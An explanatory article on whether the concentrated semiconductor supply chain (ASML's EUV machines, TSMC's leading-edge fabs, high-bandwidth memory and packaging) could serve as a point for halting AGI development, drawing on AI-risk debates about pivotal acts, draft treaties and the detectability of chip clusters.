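# Semiconductor Supply-Chain Chokepoints as Targets for Stopping AGI Development

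## What would stopping AGI development at a chokepoint have to achieve?

Semiconductor supply-chain chokepoints are steps in chipmaking that only a few suppliers can perform and that nobody could quickly replace. Advanced AI runs on enormous numbers of advanced chips, and nearly all of those chips depend on a handful of these steps. Some writers on AI risk therefore argue that governments, or some other actor, could stop the development of artificial general intelligence by disabling or controlling those steps. They add that this would take far less power than disabling every AI chip already in use.

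Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do nearly the full range of intellectual work that people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions vary in how capable a system must be to qualify. Most people who want to stop or delay AGI worry that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what its makers intend (the alignment problem), and that a system far more capable than humans, with the wrong goals, could kill everyone. Many researchers think that outcome is unlikely. The chokepoint question is whether the chip supply chain would be the place to halt AGI if somebody wanted to.

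### Compute, fabs and EUV machines

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure it in chips or in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model's output fits the training data better, and each adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications and additions on matrices, which are grids of numbers. Most of the computation in training is this matrix arithmetic. AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, do far more of it at once than ordinary processors, which handle many kinds of instruction, a few at a time.

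Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, can perform at most about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the number format common in training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the lower rate, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, large for the same period, would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or a hundred thousand of them about a month. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers install them together, with very fast connections between them.

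A fab is a factory that makes chips by building up circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers, in clean rooms, over several months. The industry calls a fab leading-edge if it uses the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production at the time. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told an audience at MIT that the United States and Europe built 80 percent of the world's semiconductors in 1990 and that Asia now builds 80 percent (MIT AI Hardware Program, 2023). A speaker in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* said American production of leading-edge logic and memory chips was zero until a couple of years before the interview.

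Lithography uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and a shorter wavelength allows finer detail. The older method uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that do it. Fabs can print finer patterns with DUV machines than a single exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more.

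### An early argument about costs

The idea of slowing technology by regulating factories is older than the current AI boom. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen with figures mostly from the 2000s and early 2010s, asked whether regulating fabs could slow Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser chips. It identified manufacturing as the point of most leverage, since many chip companies only design chips and fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's manufacturing. The number of manufacturers also fell with each generation. By a count the essay cites, 20 could make chips on the old 130-nanometre process, but only five could on the 22/20-nanometre one.

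Fewer and fewer firms can afford to build fabs because the cost has risen so much. Gwern puts the cost of a fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion by 2010. He also reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was preparing one, to start in 2015, at more than $26 billion, about what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. The rise is less regular than the "second law" that Gwern quotes, by which the cost of a fab doubles every three years. The 1998 and 2010 figures imply a doubling about every seven years, and an industry estimate he quotes has fabs in 2003 costing no more than in the late 1990s while producing more.

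Gwern argues that regulation would make chips more expensive and slower to improve, as the regulator intended, even if it scattered the industry into many small fabs. Small fabs would lose the advantages of economies of scale and of the experience curve, the tendency of manufacturers to make a product better and more cheaply the more of it they have made.

Gwern also argued that Moore's law could be slowed despite having run for more than 60 years, since nobody had seriously tried to slow it and governments had subsidised chip research throughout. Technologies have declined under political pressure before, and Gwern cited Ming China's abandonment of sea voyages and Tokugawa Japan's suppression of firearms. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries and low-power uses, and slower growth would lead to deaths. Gwern acknowledged these harms but did not argue that a slowdown would be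 worth them, and considered only whether it was feasible.

Gwern's essay was about delaying whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, rather than AGI. Its estimates of the compute needed for emulation range from $10^{18}$ to $10^{43}$ FLOP per second. AGI written from scratch might need much less if programmers found efficient algorithms, so on this view a hardware slowdown raises the chance that AGI arrives before emulation. AI has since turned out to need more compute than this view implies, which makes the argument about fabs more relevant to AGI. But the concern that better software could substitute for missing hardware is as old as the idea itself.

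### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

How good a halt in chip production looks depends on the standard used to judge it. The most demanding standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on AI risk. On the website Arbital, he defined a "pivotal" event as one that makes a large difference a billion years later. This definition included bad events, such as a hostile AI taking over the universe. On 16 November 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI changed the page with Yudkowsky's agreement, because researchers kept needing a short name for the good events alone. Since then, a pivotal act has meant an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and the bad events have been called existential catastrophes.

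In practice, people use "pivotal act" to mean a deliberate action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, usually by preventing anyone from building unsafe AGI. The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars would not qualify, because neither determines how AI turns out. Arbital listed a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, and current treaty proposals targeting chip production would set up less than that.

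In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky hopes for a powerful AGI that performs some "pivotal superhuman engineering task" without killing most people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, summarized the position as holding that every known pivotal act that would stop further AGIs requires a powerful AGI to carry it out. On this view, people would have to build a powerful AGI safely to stop others from building one unsafely. A narrower target would avoid this problem if people could reach it by ordinary means, and by 2022 some writers were arguing that governments could.

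In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected to a single actor imposing a halt on the world. He argued that a company planning to do so gives its rivals and every government good reason to distrust it. He proposed considering "pivotal processes" instead, in which many actors and legitimate institutions reach the same result together. For chips, a treaty that closes fabs and an attack that destroys them might reduce output equally but otherwise have very different consequences.

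### The 2021 exchange about fabs

In November 2021 MIRI published a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment. In the comments, a reader raised the destruction of every semiconductor fab on Earth as a drastic step that would not require AGI. Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because "a generation later" people would have rebuilt the fabs and be back in the same position, or algorithms would have improved enough to run AGI on the old GPU farms. He thought the lost decade would make the world different but not obviously better.

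He then described something that would count: machines that melted all the GPU farms and prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development indefinitely, whereas losing the fabs would only cause a costly delay. He did not mean it as a plan, and has said that he uses the example because it is unrealistic, since getting tiny machines to operate safely all over the planet would itself be an enormous alignment problem.

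A reader of Critch's criticism made the converse point in 2022, that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal on its own either, because the fabs would keep making new ones. The problem therefore involves both the stock of AI chips that already exist and the flow of new ones that the industry produces each year. Closing the fabs cuts off the flow but leaves the existing chips running.

### Four tests

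Yudkowsky's reply covers most of the obstacles to a chokepoint strategy, but the conditions can be stated a little more exactly. Let $C$ be the total FLOP needed to train an AGI with today's methods, and $K$ the most FLOP that one developer could get from existing chips in a training run of tolerable length. Closing every fab can stop AGI only if $K < C$, because otherwise a developer could train it on existing chips. One participant in the 2021 thread pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and that removing more computers to be safe would do more damage to the economy.

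Suppose the stock falls short. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, then eats into the gap. If better methods divide the requirement by a factor $a$ every year, the existing chips become sufficient after

$$t = \frac{\log (C/K)}{\log a}$$

years. With a hundredfold gap and a requirement that halves every year, that is about six and a half years. If the requirement falls to a quarter every year, it is a little over three. Even a very large gap goes quickly under steady exponential progress, which is why it matters so much whether a halt on chips would also slow the research, much of which runs on chips. The weak spot in the formula is $C$. Nobody knows it, and estimates range over many orders of magnitude.

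Rebuilding also works against the halt, so it has to be slow or somebody has to be in a position to prevent it. Once better algorithms have halved the number of chips required, a half-restored fleet can be enough, so the halt may fail earlier than either the rebuilding time or the algorithmic estimate alone would suggest. Yudkowsky's "generation" and "10 years" were guesses in a comment thread, and he gave no argument for either. Preventing rebuilding would also require political support. Yudkowsky counted keeping things from falling apart afterwards as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act, and he could not see any current government or AI company knowingly going along with one. Another participant doubted that a small country could keep preventing it even if it agreed to, given the pressure it would face for having destroyed other people's property.

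The remaining condition is that the time gained must be usable. Raemon's *pivotal acts means something specific* (2022) objected to stretching the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter added that a six-year delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan that works provided humanity survives those six years. Otherwise, the halt must be able to last as long as the work takes. The commenter preferred that kind of halt because promises to manage something new within *n* years tend to fail. Several people who had been calling a delay pivotal reacted, when reminded in person of the need for a second plan, as if they had not thought of it.

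Another commenter on the same post disputed that a halt must meet this standard, arguing that the term splits a continuous range of actions in two and steers people towards heroics. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe mainly through many layers of defence, not a single decisive intervention. On that view, delaying chip production is useful as one layer among several, even if it cannot prevent catastrophe alone. The reply was that AGI destroys the world by default and that no gradual path avoids this without some major deliberate event. The two disagree about how likely catastrophe is without intervention. Someone who puts it at 10 percent can value a five-year delay for its marginal benefit, while someone who thinks it nearly certain has to consider what happens after the delay ends.

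The reader who had brought up the fabs in 2021 also argued that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would give researchers between 5 and 20 times as long to solve alignment. The reader would "definitely" call that gain pivotal. This seems right about the value of time, provided that alignment research could make progress without newer and larger models to study.

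Closing the fabs would have less effect the closer AGI is. A developer six months from AGI already has the chips, or will have them within weeks, so the closure would hardly change the date. A ten-year delay would then also require dealing with existing chips, a harder task that the fab proposal was supposed to avoid. If AGI is two years away, some of the necessary chips do not exist yet, and the closure would have a partial effect. If it is ten years away, nearly all of them have yet to be made, and the closure would have its full effect, but few governments would feel the urgency to attempt it.

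## Which steps in making AI chips depend on only a few companies?

Several companies handle an AI chip between its design and its installation in a server. Nvidia designed the H100, for example, but owns no chip factories. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, using lithography machines from ASML. Other factories, mostly in South Korea, make the memory. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on one base, and an electronics manufacturer fits the packages into servers, usually eight to a server.

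Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments could regulate AI through compute partly because the AI chip supply chain is so concentrated. They added that new companies find it hard to enter and that existing suppliers cannot raise output quickly. However, some of their market-share figures date from 2020, and suppliers at some steps would be much harder to replace than at others.

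### Design

Sastry and colleagues, using sources from 2021 and 2023, put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 percent. That figure excludes the chips that Google and others design for themselves, which have become a large business. In Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce cites custom processors such as Google's TPUs, along with GPUs, as a reason leading-edge capacity was tight.

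Rivals find Nvidia's software as hard to match as its hardware. Researchers have written AI programs for Nvidia's tools for well over a decade, and a chip that runs those programs badly is hard to sell. Still, design is a poor place to halt production, because once a fab has the masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, it can keep printing the chip for years without the designer's help.

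### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

$$d = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $\mathrm{NA}$ (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and $k_1$ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which is why the industry calls them immersion machines. Their limit is therefore about 36 nanometres, and about 38 in practice. At EUV's 13.5 nanometres, even a machine with a much smaller NA of 0.33 prints details of about 13 nanometres, and the newest kind, called High-NA, reaches 8 with an NA of 0.55.

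DUV machines can print features below their single-exposure limit by exposing the wafer repeatedly, but this takes up to 34 patterning steps at the 7-nanometre generation, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. (Names like "7-nanometre" label generations of manufacturing process and no longer match any dimension on the chip.) Each extra step takes time and risks misaligning the layers. A leading-edge fab needs both kinds of machine, because DUV does most of the patterning even in TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

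EUV light is extremely hard to produce. In an EUV machine, a generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc so that the main pulse can vaporise more of it. The main pulse turns the tin into a plasma that radiates at many wavelengths, including 13.5 nanometres. According to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* and ASML, the machine does this 50,000 times a second. The laser comes from the German company TRUMPF, which developed an amplifier for it. TRUMPF says that producing the light without a laser would take particle accelerators the size of football pitches.

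Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. The German optics company ZEISS makes the mirrors and coats them with more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent ($0.7^{11}$) remains after eleven reflections, and the light source has to be very powerful to compensate. The mirrors also have to be so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre tall. ZEISS needs months to make a single mirror.

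ZEISS and its partners worked on EUV technology for more than 25 years, and ZEISS has applied for over 1,500 related patents. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause on superintelligent AI, judges it likely in *Building the Pause Button* that no other company could make the EUV optics. According to the blog longform.social, which draws on ASML's annual report, ZEISS is also the only supplier of optics for ASML's older machines.

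To compete with ASML in EUV lithography, a company would need a light source, a set of mirrors and a way to make them work together at nanometre precision before selling anything. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 staff and €4.7 billion of research and development spending that year. Its few EUV customers, mainly TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, have already tuned their production to its machines. Japan's Nikon and Canon, which used to compete with ASML at the leading edge, still sell older types of lithography machine but no EUV ones. ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market across all types of machine.

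An ordinary EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million and a High-NA one about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML shipped only 48 in 2025. An investor in a rival would have to pay for perhaps two decades of development to win part of a market with about five large buyers. A government might still do it for strategic reasons, and China has been trying.

### A fleet of 314 machines

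There are so few EUV machines that ASML can list them all. In 2026 it prepared a document for officials in Washington who suspected that one had reached China. Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* describes the document, which Bloomberg saw. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. It said that it can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connection across the fleet, and that customers cannot remove or relocate a machine without its involvement. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, later repeated that the company knows where every machine is and how it is running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026).

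ASML wrote the document to clear itself, so its claims deserve some caution, but the officials who doubted them offered no public evidence of a missing machine. The size and upkeep of the machines support the company's main point. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs around 200 tonnes and needs constant maintenance from ASML's engineers. Intel has said that a High-NA machine arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. No other part of the supply chain has such a short and complete inventory. Millions of AI chips exist, for example, and a thief could hide a box of them in a car.

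### Leading-edge fabs

TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors. Sastry and colleagues put its share of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below at about 90 percent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest, and PauseAI also puts TSMC's share of modern AI chips at roughly 90 percent. Across contract chipmaking of every kind, TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

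The 72.5 percent figure probably understates TSMC's share of AI chip production, because the total includes older processes in which TSMC has many competitors. The total also leaves out chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. According to TrendForce, orders for AI servers kept TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nanometre lines full throughout the quarter (聯合新聞網, *研調：台積電第2季晶圓代工市占72.5%創新高穩居龍頭 擴大和三星差距*, 2026).

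One barrier to entry is the cost of a modern fab, which PauseAI puts at $10 billion to $20 billion. But Samsung's record suggests that money and equipment are not enough. Samsung has both, including the same EUV machines from ASML that TSMC uses, and its share of contract chipmaking still fell from 9.4 percent in 2024 to 7.2 percent in 2025. A leading-edge chip goes through many hundreds of process steps, and a small error at any of them can ruin it. TSMC's engineers have learned by trial and error how to keep the share of working chips high, and much of what they know has not been written down in a form that another company could follow.

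MIRI researchers have written that two or three plants run the process most AI chips use, and elsewhere that there are dozens of advanced fabs. Both counts can be right, since the first covers only one process.

The short list is plausible because AI processors use few wafers. An H100 processor covers 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month could print about 36 million H100s a year before losses to defects, more than Nvidia needed in any year up to 2025. Nvidia also had its main AI chips of that period made with one family of TSMC processes, which only some of TSMC's plants run.

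The long list includes every plant that could switch to AI chips or that makes some part of one. It covers TSMC's other leading-edge plants, those of Samsung, Intel and SMIC, and the factories that make advanced memory. Its length depends on which chips count as advanced and what counts as one plant. American export rules treat logic chips as advanced from 16 or 14 nanometres down, which covers many more plants than a cut-off at 5. Analysts may also count a campus with several factory buildings as one plant or several. As a rough check, if a large plant uses 10 to 20 EUV machines, the fleet of 314 would equip about 16 to 31 plants, including memory factories.

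Targeting the short list is enough to stop production of current AI chips soon. To keep production stopped, a government would need to target most of the long list, because designers could move their chips to another company's process. That move usually takes more than a year of redesign and may produce a worse chip, but it is much quicker than building a fab.

### Memory, packaging and servers

Processors can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reduce the time spent waiting. The manufacturer stacks memory chips and links them with thousands of vertical copper connections, and the packaging plant puts the stack right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in volume at the current standard. SK Hynix is the largest and had more than half of the market in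 2025 by most estimates, but the split changes quickly as Nvidia approves each supplier's latest version.

Stacking is difficult because errors compound. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, only about 89 percent of stacks work ($0.99^{12}$), and at 95 percent per layer just over half do. A company that makes good ordinary memory could still lose money on HBM for years. The newest version, HBM4, also needs a logic chip at the bottom of each stack. Samsung makes this chip in its own contract-manufacturing business, so part of the memory supply now depends on logic fabs.

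Memory makers have also become major customers for EUV machines. They bought 46 percent of ASML's equipment by value in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Cutting off the supply of EUV machines would therefore hold back advanced memory as well as processors.

Packaging connects the processor to its memory through a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. PauseAI says the Taiwanese firm ASE is probably the largest packaging company. But for Nvidia's chips, TSMC does much of the most demanding work itself, using a process it calls CoWoS, and ASE, Amkor and others do parts of it. The wiring is far coarser than the processor's circuits, so packaging plants can use older, cheaper equipment. They can expand faster than fabs, and more companies could learn the work.

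Server assembly has the most suppliers. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, but many electronics companies could do it after some months of preparation.

Several materials also come from a handful of firms. PauseAI names Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic as suppliers of silicon wafers, and says photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, comes from mostly Japanese companies. Nearly every chip is made with these materials, so cutting off the supply would also stop production of chips for cars, phones and medical equipment. That makes them a bad target for limiting AI alone.

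### Ranking the steps

A step makes a better chokepoint if few companies can do it, replacing them would take a long time, and outsiders can see whether they have stopped. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Step | Who can do it | Time for a newcomer to catch up | Visibility from outside | When a halt would reduce AI chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with Zeiss for the optics | Probably more than a decade | Very high | Slowly, over years |
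| Leading-edge processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Many years | High | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years | High for the factory, lower for the product | Within months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE and a few others | One to three years | Moderate | Within weeks |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD and others | Several years, mostly for software | Low | After years |
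| Server assembly | Many companies | Months | Moderate | Within weeks, until others take over |

EUV machines come first on all three criteria. Fabs come second because they are large, use a great deal of electricity, and make purchases that outsiders can track. Sastry and colleagues thought it unlikely that a fab would secretly make AI chips, and suggested that inspectors could check instruments on the equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Memory factories are just as easy to find, but the same factory can make HBM and ordinary memory, so an inspector would have to look inside to tell which it was making. Packaging is easier to replace and move. Design ranks below packaging, despite Nvidia's dominance, because stopping designers does not stop the fabs, and a design team can work in any office. Server assembly comes last.

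EUV machines have the opposite problem, which the three criteria miss. Let $S$ be the stock of AI chips in the world, $N$ the number of EUV machines at work, and $c$ the number of AI chips that each machine supports per year. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = cN.$$

If ASML stopped delivering machines, $N$ would stay constant and the stock of chips would keep growing by $cN$ a year. If the fabs stopped, that growth would fall to zero. It would also fall to zero without HBM or packaging, at least for the chips that need them.

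ASML's production plans give a rough estimate of the delay. ASML (2026) expects to have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to raise that by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering another 30 percent increase for 2028. Tom's Hardware estimates that these increases would bring capacity to about 85 and 110 machines. With these deliveries, the fleet would grow from 314 to about 574 machines in three years. If it stayed at 314 instead, it would be 83 percent of its projected size after one year, 68 percent after two and 55 percent after three. These percentages are approximate because some of the 2026 machines were already among the 314 and old machines retire.

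New machines are also faster. The model from around 2021 processes 160 wafers an hour, the current standard model up to 230, and its successor, due in 2027, up to 260. If the existing fleet averages 180, then after three years a halt on new machines would leave the world with about 46 percent of the EUV capacity it would otherwise have had. Growth would be much lower, but chip output would never fall below its starting level, and it might even rise because ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. A halt that also covered upgrades and maintenance would have an effect sooner, though public information does not show how much sooner.

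Closing the fabs, memory plants or packaging plants would affect the supply of AI chips within weeks or months. The effect would be delayed because a wafer spends months in the fab and manufacturers hold some finished parts in stock. If every leading-edge fab closed, packaging plants could keep working until they ran out of processors. Closing the packaging plants would stop production of finished chips almost at once, but the fabs could keep stockpiling processors to be packaged when those plants reopened.

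### Which way concentration is moving in 2026

Contract chipmaking is becoming more concentrated. TSMC's share rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025 and 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC accounted for 78.7 percent of the revenue that the ten largest contract chipmakers added that quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). The three largest Chinese firms had a combined share of 8.5 percent, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, even though they had built a lot of capacity in older processes.

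The location of leading-edge chipmaking is changing a little. TSMC has begun making leading-edge chips in the United States, and Intel makes its 18A generation there in volume. Some of Intel's PC processors are now made with High-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). These plants would matter if something happened to Taiwan, though TSMC's American fabs don't reduce dependence on TSMC. Equipment purchases give some idea of where capacity will be in a few years. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32 percent of ASML's equipment sales, South Korea for 31 percent and the United States for 13 percent. Europe's share fell to zero, and ASML said it had sold "absolutely nothing" there that year, according to DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*.

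Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the window for controlling AI hardware through concentrated manufacturing is narrowing. TSMC's market share suggests the opposite so far. The argument looks stronger for the years after 2028, when new fabs and Chinese alternatives may matter more if they can make competitive AI chips in volume.

Memory is the step where supply has tightened most visibly. TrendForce reported an across-the-board memory shortage in the second quarter of 2026, and ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75 percent over the year. Much of that equipment goes to the same few producers, so output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will grow without many more companies making it. While the shortage lasts, no producer has spare HBM capacity to replace the output of one that stops, so memory is a stronger chokepoint than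 the small number of suppliers alone would make it.

The main weakness of EUV as a chokepoint is that some AI chips can be made without it. Chinese chipmakers use immersion DUV machines to make 7-nanometre-class AI processors, at a higher cost per chip. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates that these chipmakers have 343 such machines, including 270 of one model suited to this work. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, an article in Tom's Hardware, says the total seems plausible but some of the group's other estimates look questionable. The American company Groq has sold AI chips made with a 14-nanometre process, which needs no EUV. Groq's design also keeps its working memory on the processor, so it doesn't need HBM. Each chip holds so little data that running a large model takes hundreds of them, which is one reason developers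 have not used such chips to train frontier models.

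## Would stopping chip production take less capability than disabling every AI chip?

Anyone trying to halt AGI by targeting hardware would have to find the hardware, disable it, keep it disabled, and survive the reaction of everyone who wanted it back. Yudkowsky's usual example, melting every GPU on Earth, is hard in all four respects. Closing the fabs is far easier in some respects and hardly easier in others.

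In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called "burn all GPUs" a mild overestimate of the power somebody would need to stop others from destroying the world with AGI within months or a few years. Anyone who thinks closing a few dozen chip factories would be enough must think it is a very large overestimate. Yudkowsky also argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that would stop every other AGI, that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous, and that people could not simply do now without it. Closing the factories is no counterexample, because states could do it today. His objection to closing them, elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, is that restraint by the powerful only postpones the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

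The table compares four ways of acting on chips. Its entries for duration and actors are rough judgements. Only the first way removes existing chips.

| Way of acting | Sites and their visibility | How long it must last | Who could do it | Need for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling all deployed chips | Probably thousands of sites, many of them small and hard to see | Permanently, because the fabs would keep making new chips | Nobody at present | Probably, to reach the small sites |
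| Disabling production by force | A few dozen plants, all easy to see | Until the owners give up rebuilding | A few military powers | None |
| Controlling production by law | The same plants, with inspectors inside | As long as the governments keep agreeing | The governments that host the plants and the equipment makers | None |
| Withholding by the suppliers | A handful of companies | Until managers change their minds or lose their jobs | ASML, TSMC or the three makers of HBM | None |

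### Finding chips and finding fabs

MIRI's researchers think a cluster of 100,000 linked AI chips would be easy to find, and that one of 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

Large clusters are harder to hide than small ones largely because they use so much electricity. An H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, a little more than the average American home. A cluster of 100,000 uses about as much power as all the homes in a mid-sized city, and few buildings use that much. A cluster of 1,000 uses 1.4 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory or a large hospital. A hundred chips use less than a typical American supermarket. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the same amount of compute gets easier to hide with each generation.

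Small clusters matter because compute adds up over time. At the practical speed of an H100, about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, 80 of them would complete $10^{24}$ FLOP in a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above that limit altogether. It would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, and 16 H100s would need five years to reach the limit. But someone could violate the treaty with 80, and MIRI expects clusters of about that size to be difficult to find.

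A training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP is not obviously dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows which scale is dangerous and a limit set too high could be catastrophic.

In their draft, Scher and colleagues also argue that old chips need to be tracked down even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and inspectors locate 99 percent of them. The 100,000 still missing could do a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in about a month if somebody brought them together. Doing so would make the chips visible again, so anyone who keeps them hidden gives up much of their usefulness for large runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

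A complete search gets much harder as the number of sites grows. If inspectors find each site independently with probability $p$, they find all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.999$ and 30 sites, they succeed 97 percent of the time. With 10,000 sites and the same $p$, they succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. A halt can tolerate some misses, but a search this large would almost always miss some sites, and nobody could be sure how many. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

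Nobody has to search for fabs the way they would for hidden AI chips. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as a cluster of 100,000 H100s. More importantly, its owner cannot hide it by splitting it up. People can scatter AI chips across smaller clusters that still work, but each wafer has to pass through every type of machine in the fab's process, so a tenth of a fab is at best a research line that turns out a few wafers at enormous cost.

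It is hard to tell from outside what processor fabs and memory factories are making. Outside analysts cannot say with any confidence how many of China's 7-nanometre wafers become AI processors and how many become phone chips, so a government that wanted to ban only the AI chips would need access to the plants.

### The 2022 exchange under "AGI Ruin"

If the plants are so easy to find, why has nobody with the power to close them done so? A commenter on *AGI Ruin* raised a similar question in 2022, arguing that the United States could destroy all sufficiently advanced fabs right then, without AGI, and asking whether that would be a pivotal act. The commenter thought existing hardware might already be enough for AGI but plausibly wasn't, and that stopping hardware progress would slow AGI development a lot either way.

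Another participant answered "sort of" and had two doubts. The first was whether anyone could do it. Something would have to change before the American government would want to, and afterwards it would need to keep its legitimacy and its ability to act again whenever somebody rebuilt. The act might start a third world war if rival powers did not agree, or the work might move underground.

The other doubt was whether the world would end up better off. The participant thought that humanity could probably protect itself from asteroids and cure diseases with the hardware of the 2010s, or perhaps that of the 2020s or 2030s. Some ways of slowing hardware would therefore improve matters, in the participant's view, and people should try to bring them about legitimately. But the participant was "pretty confused" about what to do without a plan for turning years of limited hardware into progress on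 alignment. More capable AI makes both alignment research and dangerous things easier. The participant guessed that the net effect was bad but wanted to hear the arguments on both sides.

The original commenter accepted most of this and pointed out that "burn all GPUs" does no better on any of these questions. This seems right, and people often overlook it when they compare the two. Melting the GPUs would also enrage rival powers, require somebody to keep new ones from being made, and leave the alignment problem unsolved. It looks more achievable only to someone who thinks building an aligned AGI is easier than convincing the American government that AI is an existential threat.

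The commenter also thought that negotiation and regulation, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, would be much better than bombing. If a small number of decision-makers in Washington and Beijing, and perhaps in some companies, were convinced of the risk, they could agree to slow hardware progress. The commenter thought they hadn't done so because the arguments were unconvincing, and didn't find them convincing either. The commenter also argued that cutting-edge fabs were too expensive for work continuing in secret to be a realistic concern. That is right about fabs, but existing chips and research on algorithms could still be hidden.

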